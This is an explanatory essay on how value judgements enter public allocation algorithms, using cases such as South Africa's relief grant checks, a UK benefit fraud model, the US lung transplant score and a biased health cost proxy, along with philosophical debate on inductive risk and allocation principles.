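# Value judgements in public decision algorithms, and how far machines can interpret rules and weigh consequences

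## What these systems decide and how they are built

An allocation system automatically decides who gets a public benefit, burden or service, or ranks people for one. A benefit can be a monthly grant or a council flat, a burden can be a fraud investigation, and a service can be a transplant. Tax and benefit offices have automated parts of this work for decades. The technology ranges from a short list of conditions to statistical models whose workings nobody wrote down line by line. People call all of it AI, including software that only looks up records and compares two numbers.

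### Three cases

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a monthly payment to working-age adults who cannot support themselves. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, at R350 a month and later raised it to R370, about 23 US dollars. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the scheme, describes the eligibility check. A person applies online. The social security agency compares the application with government records on identity, unemployment insurance, student aid and tax, and asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account. Anyone with more than R624 a month does not qualify. Rejected applicants get a short code as the reason. The *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that brought the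 court case, includes examples such as "identity verification failed" and "alternative income source identified". The income code made up 71% of the rejections that the institute tabulated for December 2023 to February 2024.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk score to choose which requests for Universal Credit advances to inspect more closely. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025, and estimates that fraud and error on them came to between £0 and £60 million. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, a model uses live data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests scoring above a threshold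 go to staff, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. A member of staff reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. By DWP's own measure, the model is around three times more effective than a random sample at finding risky requests.

Donated lungs in the United States go to patients by points. Each time a donor's lungs become available, a computer draws up an ordered list of the medically eligible candidates. The candidate at the top gets the first chance to accept, and if the answer is no, the offer passes down the list. HRSA's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, which the US Health Resources and Services Administration updated in May 2026, gives the arithmetic. Every candidate has eight attributes, each with a rating r between 0 and 1 and a weight w:

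score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

A weight is a number that sets how much one person's gain, or one kind of outcome, counts against another. Here the weights add up to 100. Expected survival over the next year without a transplant and expected survival over the five years after one carry 23.6 points each. Being under eighteen at registration carries 18.9, and a short distance between the two hospitals carries up to 15. Blood type, height, antibodies that rule out many donors, and having once been a living donor carry 4.7 each.

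The ratings need a formula too. For a patient aged twelve or over, the urgency rating is (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24, where d is the number of days in the next year that the patient is expected to live without a transplant. The curve is steep for patients close to death and almost flat for the rest. A patient with 30 expected days scores about 4.4 points more than one with 60, while the gap between 300 and 330 days is about 0.4 points. HRSA writes that the shapes of such scales come from "data analysis or value judgements". A value judgement is one that facts alone do not settle, about what matters or whose claim is stronger.

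### Four designs

In the oldest design, people write every rule by hand. The system takes in facts about a person in fixed fields (age, income last month, other grants) and returns a yes or no, an amount of money, or a reason code. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a programmer can point to the line that produced a refusal. The South African check is mostly of this kind. Writing conditions from legislation in a form a computer can execute is called rules as code.

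In statistical prediction, developers start with past cases whose outcomes they know, and a fitting procedure finds the combinations of characteristics that went with the outcome, so nobody writes the conditions. The finished model takes the characteristics of a new case and produces a probability or a score. Somebody still has to decide what should happen at 0.3 or at 0.8. What the model predicts also depends on how the records define the outcome. DWP fitted its advances model to the outcomes of past advances, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, counts a referral as correct when a member of staff went on to refuse payment. The refusal is a proxy for fraud, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place.

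An optimisation or matching system takes in a pool of people, the things to hand out, the constraints, and a formula for scoring possible results. It produces either a ranked list or a complete assignment, and the two can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a council has two empty flats, one on the ground floor and one up three flights of stairs, and two households to house. The household at the top of the list could live in either flat but slightly prefers the ground floor, while the other includes someone who cannot climb stairs. If the council works down the list, the first household takes the ground-floor flat and the second is left without a home. A program that maximises the number of households housed would give the first household the upstairs flat, so that both have a home. The lung score is of the simpler, ranking kind and reorders the candidates for each donor.

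A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. It takes in text, such as a passage of legislation, a claimant's letter and an instruction to apply one to the other, and produces text, such as a summary, a draft decision or a set of reasons. It needs less specified beforehand than other designs, because neither the facts nor the rule have to be entered in fixed fields. Some systems take in text but are not language models in this sense. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that takes in the messages claimants write to their case managers and predicts whether a message may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent ones sooner. Because its output is a prediction, it is best thought of as statistical prediction that uses words as data.

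Real systems mix these designs. The lung score combines statistical estimates of survival with hand-written rules that give children under twelve a fixed number of points, and patients are then ranked by score.

### From purpose to correction

Whatever the design, a series of choices connects the reason for a public scheme with what happens to a particular person.

1. *Public purpose.* A legislature or agency chooses what the scheme is for, such as relieving hunger or saving lives.
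2. *Target.* Designers choose the quantity that the system will predict, maximise or minimise on behalf of that purpose.
3. *Weights.* Designers, or a committee above them, choose how much each person's gain and each kind of outcome counts.
4. *Cut-off.* The agency chooses the score above or below which the system acts.
5. *Legal rule.* Drafters and programmers choose the reading of the law that the machine will apply, including for general words that have unclear cases as well as clear ones.
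6. *Facts.* The agency chooses what counts as evidence about a person, and which source prevails when two disagree.
7. *Decision.* The agency chooses what follows from the output, and whether a person or the machine puts it into effect.
8. *Effects.* Evaluators choose which results to measure afterwards, on whom, and for how long.
9. *Correction.* Lawmakers and agencies choose who may challenge a result, with what evidence, and who can change the system itself.

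People can make these choices in any order, and without noticing them. The South African grant illustrates most of them. Its purpose was to relieve hunger, and its target was whether a person had insufficient means in a given month. Every successful applicant got the same sum, so the weights were equal. The cut-off was R595 in August 2021 (for appeals only), R350 from April 2022, and later R624. The legal rule depended on the meaning of "income" and "financial support". The challengers wanted "income" to mean money that arrives regularly from work, business or investments, but the application form also asked about gifts and donations. On the facts, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. Under the April 2022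 regulations, the bank's figure prevailed if it conflicted with the government's databases. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, a drop that Twala attributes to the stricter criteria. Correction was weak because applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal.

A system makes a false positive when it acts on someone it should have left alone, and a false negative when it fails to act on someone it should have reached. Whether a mistake is a false positive or a false negative therefore depends on what the action is. For the fraud score the action is a check, so an honest claimant whom the model flags is a false positive. For the grant the action is payment, so a destitute applicant whom the system turns away is a false negative. Downstream consequences are the effects of a decision that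 the target does not record, including later effects and effects on other people. For example, a refused applicant may then fail to pay the rent.

### Deciding and advising

A system decides when its output takes effect without anyone exercising judgement on the case. It advises when a person considers the case before the output takes effect and is free to depart from it. Human review is that person's power to check, change or overturn an automated decision.

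One system can make some decisions itself and leave others to staff. DWP states that its advances model involves "no automated decision making", because a member of staff decides every request that the model flags. But according to the same record, flagged requests that staff approve take a median of one day longer than requests "approved automatically". So a member of staff makes every refusal that starts with the model, but a request can be approved without a staff decision.

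Legal duties can depend on how much a system influences a decision, and governments change the threshold. US federal agencies must report extra information, such as on testing and appeals, about their most consequential uses of AI. In 2024 this category covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes; in 2025 it covered those whose output is "the principal basis" for them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had dropped out of the category, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

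An official who signs off on a score may add little to it, even when acting in good faith. Sometimes the regulations leave the official nothing to decide, as when South Africa made the bank's figure conclusive. Sometimes the official sees only the data that the machine has already processed, and so has no independent ground for disagreeing. An official who signs eighty files in an eight-hour day also has only six minutes for each, and agreeing with the score is quicker than writing down why it is wrong. Scores also determine which cases officials see. Reviewers do not look at cases that a fraud model passes over, and a patient far down the lung transplant list may never receive an offer for a doctor to consider.

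Designers can counter some of this. DWP does not show its reviewers a risk score or tell them that the model referred a case, and it mixes in control cases so that being sent for review is not in itself a sign of guilt. These measures protect the reviewer's judgement, but they do nothing about cases that are never sent for review.

### Use in 2026

The fullest public count comes from the United States. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the inventory published on 14 April lists 3,611 uses for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. It reports growth of 105% over 2024, while Brookings, using a different 2024 total, reports 69%. Most entries are not allocation systems, and many only streamline office work. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, and more than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required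 information on risk management.

State governments run food assistance, which reaches roughly 36 million Americans. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, Newsweek) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that uses AI to analyse cases and flag possible errors. States have a financial motive to reduce errors, because a new federal law will eventually make most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more pay part of the cost of benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%.

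In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said in July 2025 that the advances model was the only machine-learning model it ran at scale. A minister said on 22 October 2026 that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That statement is consistent with the department's use of the advances model only if a staff check before payment does not count as an investigation. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that by November the department was also testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

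The South African system is still before the courts. The High Court declared the bank and database checks invalid in January 2025, and the state's appeal reached the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). The social development department has defended bank verification as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing an applicant's means (Daily Maverick, 2026). The court had not ruled by 25 November, and Damons (2026) writes that the department cannot finalise its policy on basic income support until it does.

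## Why selecting outcomes requires value judgements

A council has two empty flats and four households that want one. Its analysts have estimated each household's chance of serious harm, such as an emergency hospital admission, over the next year with and without a flat. The council also knows how long each household has waited. The figures are invented, but suppose for now that they are exactly right.

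| Household | Risk without a flat | Risk with a flat | Reduction | Months waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 5 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40 |

If the council ranks applicants by need (their risk of harm without a flat), the flats go to A and B. If it ranks them by benefit (how much a flat would lower that risk), the flats go to B and C. If it follows the queue, they go to C and D. With no flats, the four risks add up to 2.10 expected cases of harm. Ranking by need lowers that figure by 0.50, ranking by benefit by 0.70, and following the queue by 0.35.

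It is tempting to treat the largest fall as the answer. But it is the answer only for a council that has already decided to minimise the total. Other totals have other winners:

| Flats go to | Combined risk of those housed, before housing | Fall in expected harm | Combined months waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (need) | 1.40 | 0.50 | 15 |
| B and C (benefit) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 40 |
| C and D (queue) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 70 |

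Each plan scores highest on its own measure, and there is a reasonable argument for each. A is in the most danger, and although a flat would not help A much, that is hardly A's fault. Housing B and C prevents the most harm. D joined the list more than three years ago, and people have no reason to trust the list if the council keeps passing over those at the front.

More facts can change who gets a flat. If the analysts found that a flat would cut A's risk to 0.30, A would gain more than anyone, and ranking by benefit would pick A and B, as ranking by need does. The council would still have to decide whether need and benefit together should outweigh D's 40 months.

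### The argument in general

The example follows a pattern that applies to any allocation system:

1. The system has to pick one of several available options.
2. A complete factual description of the options covers what would happen to each person under each of them.
3. More than one ranking of the options is consistent with that description.
4. Getting from the description to a choice therefore takes a rule about which differences count, and for how much.
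5. The facts do not supply that rule, so whoever does supply it makes a value judgement, knowingly or not.

A rule for ranking outcomes can exist even if nobody has written it down. An observer can often infer the weights that would produce a finished ranking.

Step 3 most needs testing, because it looks weakest when one option is better for everybody. Suppose the council could spend the same money on repairs and home visits that lowered the four risks to 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. Every household would be safer than under any of the three plans, and nobody would have to decide whose claim was stronger. The council would still have to judge that lower risk is better and that nothing outside the table, such as a promise to the people at the front of the queue, outweighs the reduction in risk, though few people would dispute that.

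Selecting an outcome always requires a value judgement, but the judgement is contentious only when the options favour different people, as they usually do when goods are scarce. For example, moving from the need plan to the benefit plan lowers C's risk from 0.40 to 0.10 but raises A's from 0.70 to 0.80. If one option is worse for everybody than another, designers can reject it before any debate about values.

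### What Arrow's theorem adds

Holding a vote may not spare the council from making a judgement, because a majority can prefer another plan to whichever one the council adopts. Suppose one member ranks the plans need, benefit, queue. Another ranks them benefit, queue, need, and a third ranks them queue, need, benefit. Two of the three prefer need to benefit, two prefer benefit to the queue, and two prefer the queue to need.

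The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In the form that textbooks now use, his theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a single group ranking of three or more options. The rule has to work whatever rankings people hold, and its output has to be consistent, so that if the group puts x above y and y above z, it puts x above z. Arrow added three conditions:

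- If everybody prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all of these requirements. A council that collects everyone's values therefore still has to choose how to combine them, and any rule it chooses will fail to meet at least one requirement that looks reasonable.

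People often overstate the theorem. It does not show that group decisions are impossible or arbitrary, or that every set of rankings causes trouble. If need, benefit and waiting time are each treated as one voter ranking the four households, pairwise majorities give a clear order of B, C, A, D (although giving each criterion one vote is itself a choice of weights). The theorem also covers only rankings, which don't show how much better or worse one option is for someone. The council's table has numbers that can be compared between households, so the council can avoid the theorem by adding them up. To do that, it has to decide that a fall of 0.10 counts the same for A as for D. The theorem also does not support the five steps above, which apply equally to a single official who consults nobody.

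### The case for keeping prediction separate

Almost everyone accepts that somebody has to choose the objective, but people disagree about whether values also enter the predictions. They appear not to, because B's 0.60 is a claim about the world, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether a council cares about queues or need.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) give the most developed version of this view in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They distinguish two algorithms in screening decisions such as hiring and college admissions. The "trainer" is the fitting procedure, and the "screener" is the finished model that scores new applicants. People choose the outcome to predict, the candidate predictors and the past cases to learn from. The data then determine which predictors the screener uses. If left-handed police officers had performed about as well as right-handed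 ones, for instance, the trainer would leave out handedness. On their account, the screener follows mechanically from people's choices and cannot add bias of its own.

Besides setting a system's objective, people choose which outcome to train it on and what information to give it. A police force that trains its hiring system on arrests will hire people who are good at making arrests, and may miss those who are good at building trust in a neighbourhood. An employer that records which school applicants went to, but not how well they did there, will underrate good students from bad schools. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations record all these choices, so that an outsider can rerun the training and check the results.

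They also argue that algorithms make value judgements easier to see. A university that cares about both first-year grades and racial diversity can rank applicants by predicted grades within each group, then compare the average grade for different mixes. This shows how much average grades fall as diversity rises, but the university still has to decide whether the added diversity is worth the lower grades. The council can make a similar comparison. Choosing by need rather than benefit leads to 0.20 more expected cases of harm, and choosing by place in the queue leads to 0.35 more. An official who chose between households by instinct would not have seen these figures.

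Better prediction can also reduce the conflict. In earlier work on New York's pre-trial decisions, a team that included Kleinberg and Ludwig found that ranking defendants by predicted risk could in principle allow the city to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. That comes close to being better for everybody, but the algorithm might detain some people whom a judge would have released. The city would also have to decide how to use the improvement, since it could instead jail as many people as before and have less crime.

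### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the main argument against a clean separation in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

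Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the reasoning but rejected the premise that scientists should accept hypotheses. He argued that if accepting hypotheses takes value judgements, scientists should instead report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He imagined a test suggesting that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The same probability could be high enough to use the batch on pet monkeys but too low to use it on children. How bad a mistake would be depends on the use, so the scientist cannot weigh it until somebody chooses one.

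Jeffrey's alternative is the standard account of rational choice, which multiplies how likely each result is by how good or bad it would be, then adds the products. Suppose you think the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad. The sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, so you should skate. If a soaking were ten times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 10 = −6, and you should stay on the bank, even though your estimate of the ice hasn't changed. The council could similarly have analysts estimate the risks and councillors decide what to do about them.

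### The answers to Jeffrey

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. I think they have a point about a machine's output, because a model that returns 0.60 has not accepted anything. But the people who deploy the model have accepted that its numbers are good enough to use, which is the kind of decision Rudner had in mind.

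Heather Douglas (2000) gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret them. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Animals that receive no dioxin get cancer too, so researchers have to decide how big a difference between the groups counts as a real effect. For any given experiment, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and no choice of standard reduces both. Policy makers rarely see such choices, so they cannot correct for them.

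On Douglas's account, scientists may use values only to decide how much risk of error to tolerate. Values do not count as evidence for or against a hypothesis, so scientists may not believe one because they would like it to be true.

The council's analysts face such choices. Suppose some hospital records do not give the reason for an emergency visit. Counting those visits as serious harm will overstate some households' risk, and leaving them out will understate it. Calculating and reporting the risks both ways, as Jeffrey might suggest, works well for two or three doubtful choices, but twenty yes-or-no choices have over a million combinations. The analysts therefore have to settle most of the choices themselves and report the few that matter, and they cannot tell which ones matter without some idea of which mistakes would be worst.

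Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, if a housing officer wants to know whether a household is at "high", "medium" or "low" risk, the analyst has to decide where to set the thresholds.

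### From science to algorithms

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies these arguments to machine learning, which also involves drawing uncertain conclusions from limited evidence. A program that recognises human shapes correctly 75% of the time would be tolerable for switching on office lights but disastrous in a self-driving car, so whether it is accurate enough depends on its use.

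Johnson's main case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives US judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A defender of the tool can adapt Jeffrey's reply and say that COMPAS only produces a score, which the judge decides how to use. The developer's guide puts the tool at the first of five steps, before anyone interprets the results or makes a plan. Johnson answers that scores sway judges, whatever the developer intends. She also points out that most machine learning programs use probabilities to classify people and trigger decisions, so even if Jeffrey were right about probabilities, few systems in use would be value-free.

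She also argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that even apparently neutral scientific virtues such as simplicity can carry social values. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. It took about twenty years to establish that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. The case is good evidence that a simplifying assumption can put one group at risk. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is itself a political value, because one can also describe the case as a factual mistake that better trials would have caught, which would make it another example of inductive risk.

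A technical choice, such as what data to record, can change who gets a flat even if the predictions are correct on average either way. Suppose the council's records don't distinguish households like B from households like C, and the two kinds are equally common. An accurate model would then give both a 0.50 risk of harm without a flat, and about half of them would come to harm without one. Under the need ranking, A would still get one flat, but B and C would tie for the other. If the council broke ties by waiting time, C would get the flat that B would have got with more detailed records.

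The loss function, the formula used in training to score how bad each error is, works similarly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, several common formulas lead to the same probabilities, which supports Jeffrey's view. But a simple model cannot fit everyone well, so the choice of formula affects whose risk the model gets wrong.

### On purpose, by default and through use

Values can enter a system in different ways, so people looking for them need to look in different places. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and sorts biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, technical bias from the limits of the technology and the way designers deal with them, and emergent bias from use, often after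 circumstances have changed. The paper covers only unfair bias, but value judgements in general can be divided in a similar way.

Some value judgements enter an algorithm on purpose. Somebody decides that a consideration should count and writes it in, like the extra points for children in the US lung score. These judgements can be found in the policy document or the formula. They overlap only partly with Friedman and Nissenbaum's "preexisting bias", which also includes prejudices that designers pass on without noticing.

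Some value judgements are made by default, when somebody sets a value that the software needs to run and nobody thinks of it as a policy. If a program treats missing medical records as a sign of good health, people who rarely see a doctor drop down the housing list. If it breaks ties by application number, it favours people who applied earlier. A standard cut-off of 0.5 treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Somebody has to go through the settings and the code to find these choices, because they do not appear in the written policy.

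A change in how a system is used can also introduce a new value judgement, even if its code stays the same. Johnson notes that a court could use a COMPAS score to decide who gets bail, or to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A defendant whose score is too high could lose their freedom in the first case and get extra support in the second. As in Jeffrey's vaccine example, a judgement about acceptable errors made for one use does not carry over to another. Finding such changes takes regular checks on how staff use the output.

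### Which part of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the choice of outcome, predictors and training data to the people who build the system, and use "algorithm" for what follows mechanically. Johnson counts such design choices as part of the algorithm, and so considers the algorithm value-laden. Both sides could agree on every choice behind the council's system, and on who made it, and still disagree about whether to call the algorithm neutral, though the answer would change nothing about the flats.

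How much oversight the technical work needs depends on how values enter it. If they enter only through a few choices that outsiders can inspect, a council can settle those in public, keep good records and leave the rest to its analysts. If they also enter through hundreds of small decisions about data and methods, approving the objective is not enough, and someone with authority over the values has to be involved while the analysts are working. Johnson therefore calls for ethical review boards for machine learning, like the ones that oversee research on human subjects.

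A council can test how much its analysts' modelling choices affect who gets a flat. It can keep the objective fixed, have the analysts rebuild the model with other choices they would be equally willing to defend, and count how many households move into or out of the group that gets a flat. If hardly any do, separating prediction from decision works well enough for that system, but if many do, the analysts have been deciding who gets housed through their choices about the model.

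## Choosing what the system should aim at

A purpose such as "help those who need it" is too vague to program. Need could mean having no money this month, being likely to end up in hospital next year, or having slept outside the longest. Before anyone can build the system, someone has to choose a principle for deciding whose claim comes first, then find a quantity in the records that can stand for it.

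### Need, benefit, queue or lottery

In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster examined how institutions such as transplant bodies and draft boards share out scarce goods and unwelcome duties. The justice is "local" because each institution decides how to handle its own allocation problem, and a rule that suits kidneys may not suit school places. Das's *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022) restates Elster's principles for people who design algorithms.

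Two of those principles are need and benefit, as in the council's choice between households. Most US homelessness services try to go by need. Battlefield medics go by benefit when they pass over soldiers who will recover anyway and soldiers they cannot save. Elster also lists best outcome, which is easy to confuse with benefit but picks the people who will be best off afterwards. A selective school goes by best outcome if it admits a pupil who would score 96 there and 95 elsewhere over one who would score 80 there and 60 elsewhere, even though the second pupil would benefit more.

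Going by need also reassures everyone else that the institution will not abandon them if they come to need help. Das notes that transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first even where operating earlier on healthier ones might save more life overall. Going by benefit disadvantages people who are hard to help, like household A, and they may be hard to help because earlier services failed them.

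A queue requires only the date each person joined. Officials find it hard to bend, and applicants can check their own place. But it favours people who heard about the list early and could survive the wait, and it puts people whose emergencies have just begun last. A lottery needs no information about applicants and gives everyone the same chance, which makes sense when officials cannot tell whose claim is stronger. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, suggest partial lotteries for goods such as college places and research grants, where all applicants who pass a minimum standard enter a draw. They doubt that a draw suits decisions such as setting bail. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, accept that queues and lotteries can be fairer as procedures, but point out that governments may find them ethically or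 politically impossible when some applicants need help far more than others.

### Why benefit is harder to measure than need

Ranking people by need requires predicting what will happen to each person without help. Ranking them by benefit also requires predicting what will happen with help, and only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed. Analysts can compare people who got help with similar people who did not, but the comparison is reliable only if help was given at random or the records contain the information caseworkers used to decide who got it. Das describes researchers who could study which cities suit which refugees because an agency had earlier placed families at random.

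Past help can also make predictions of need inaccurate. Wang and colleagues cite a model of hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the score would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

Designers often avoid predicting who will gain the most by assuming that the neediest people will. Research on cash transfers gives a reason to check this assumption. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, VoxDev, 2026) cites *Targeting impact versus deprivation* (Haushofer and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that the people who benefit most from a transfer are not always the poorest. In any given programme, the neediest may still gain the most.

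PROGRESA, the Mexican cash programme that started in 1997, ranked households by a poverty score, which placed indigenous households about 60% higher than other households. Because the programme reached its 506 study villages at different times, researchers could estimate how much each kind of household gained. Indigenous households gained much more, above all in consumption. Once Björkegren and colleagues allowed for this larger gain, they found no ethnic favouritism in the ranking, and some evidence that it put indigenous households slightly too low.

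The target also depends on how benefit is measured. Suppose a transfer adds $0.50 a day to the spending of a household that lives on $1 a day, and $1 a day to that of a household that lives on $3. The second household gains more in dollars, but the first gains more as a share of its spending, 50% against 33%. An agency that aims for the greatest benefit still has to decide which of these measures to use.

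### When there is very little to give

Even a correct ranking by need can have harsh effects if the budget is small. Moon and Guha compare two ways of giving priority to some categories of people. Under strict priority, the agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second. In the category where places run out, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people in that category, and people in lower categories have no chance. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed fraction of the places.

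If an agency has 50 housing places for 100 people in families and 400 single adults, strict priority for families gives each person in a family a 50% chance of a place and single adults no chance. If families get 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the chances are 35% and 3.75%. With 200 places, strict priority houses every family and a quarter of the single adults. The fixed shares would set aside 140 places for the 100 people in families, so the agency would also need a rule for the 40 left over.

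Moon and Guha applied both rules to October 2024 shelter counts from a large North American city and compared the results for refugees and non-refugees, a distinction neither rule uses. With places for 5% of the shelter population, strict priority for families would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees, because refugees are more likely to be in families. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, but a non-refugee would see that refugees had a 26% better chance of getting a place. Under the 70/30 shares, that advantage would fall to 13%.

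The paper argues that people in a shelter experience the ratio rather than the gap, which is plausible, though it includes no survey. Its weights are arbitrary, and it models a single round of allocation. Every place given to a single adult to reduce the disparity is also one that a family would have had. Still, the calculation is easy to do, and an agency can run it on its real budget before committing to a ranking.

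### From the principle to a number in the records

Agencies rarely have direct records of need or benefit, so designers look for a proxy. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how this happens in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were seeking a loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

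The team originally wanted to predict which dealer suited which customer. They first defined a good lead as one that a dealer would agree to finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which they had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. The ranges overlapped, but people at the company believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team ended up trying to predict who scored above 500. The best models did slightly better than a coin toss, and the company halted the work. The team hadn't intended to change the question, but at each step they replaced something they couldn't measure with something they could. A public agency with patchy records faces the same pressure.

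Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow tests from the social sciences for checking such substitutions. They call the thing that matters the construct, and ask whether a measurement of it is reliable (does it repeat?) and valid (is it right?). Validity is a matter of degree, and they break it into several parts. The most useful checks for a target are these:

| Check | What to ask | Example |
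|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the number stay the same when the construct has not changed? | A New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. |
| Content validity | Does it cover all of the construct, and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes without an arrest and include false arrests. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. |
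| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something that it should not? | A measure of social position that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor the model? | Height should partly predict weight. |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people act on it? | Schools judged on test scores teach to the test. |

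Some of these checks are quick. Britain's Universal Credit system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments fall in one window, and the system would treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month. Jacobs and Wallach observe that the designers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and seeing whether the calculated earnings changed.

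Agreement between measures can mislead. Two risk scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will match closely, whatever the true pattern of crime. Passi and Barocas describe a similar problem in ordinary accuracy tests. Developers usually test a model on records from the same source as the training data, so if arrests overstate crime in one group, the test data do too, and the model looks accurate. To find the error, developers need to check arrests against an outside measure and compare the people for whom the two differ.

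The choice of which people a model will cover needs the same scrutiny as the choice of proxy. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists it as a design decision alongside the choice of target and inputs, and notes that developers still lack settled protocols for testing whether any of the three is valid.

### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a failed proxy comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. They want to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest need. To identify them, they use commercial software that predicts how much each patient's care will cost, and treat that cost as a proxy for need.

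Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for one such system at a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of the score forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

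The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The scores reflected cost fairly well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap. The software did not use race as an input. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, because they received less care, so a model that predicts cost accurately will give them lower scores.

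The researchers simulated a corrected list to see how much this mattered. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the proportion of patients above it who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

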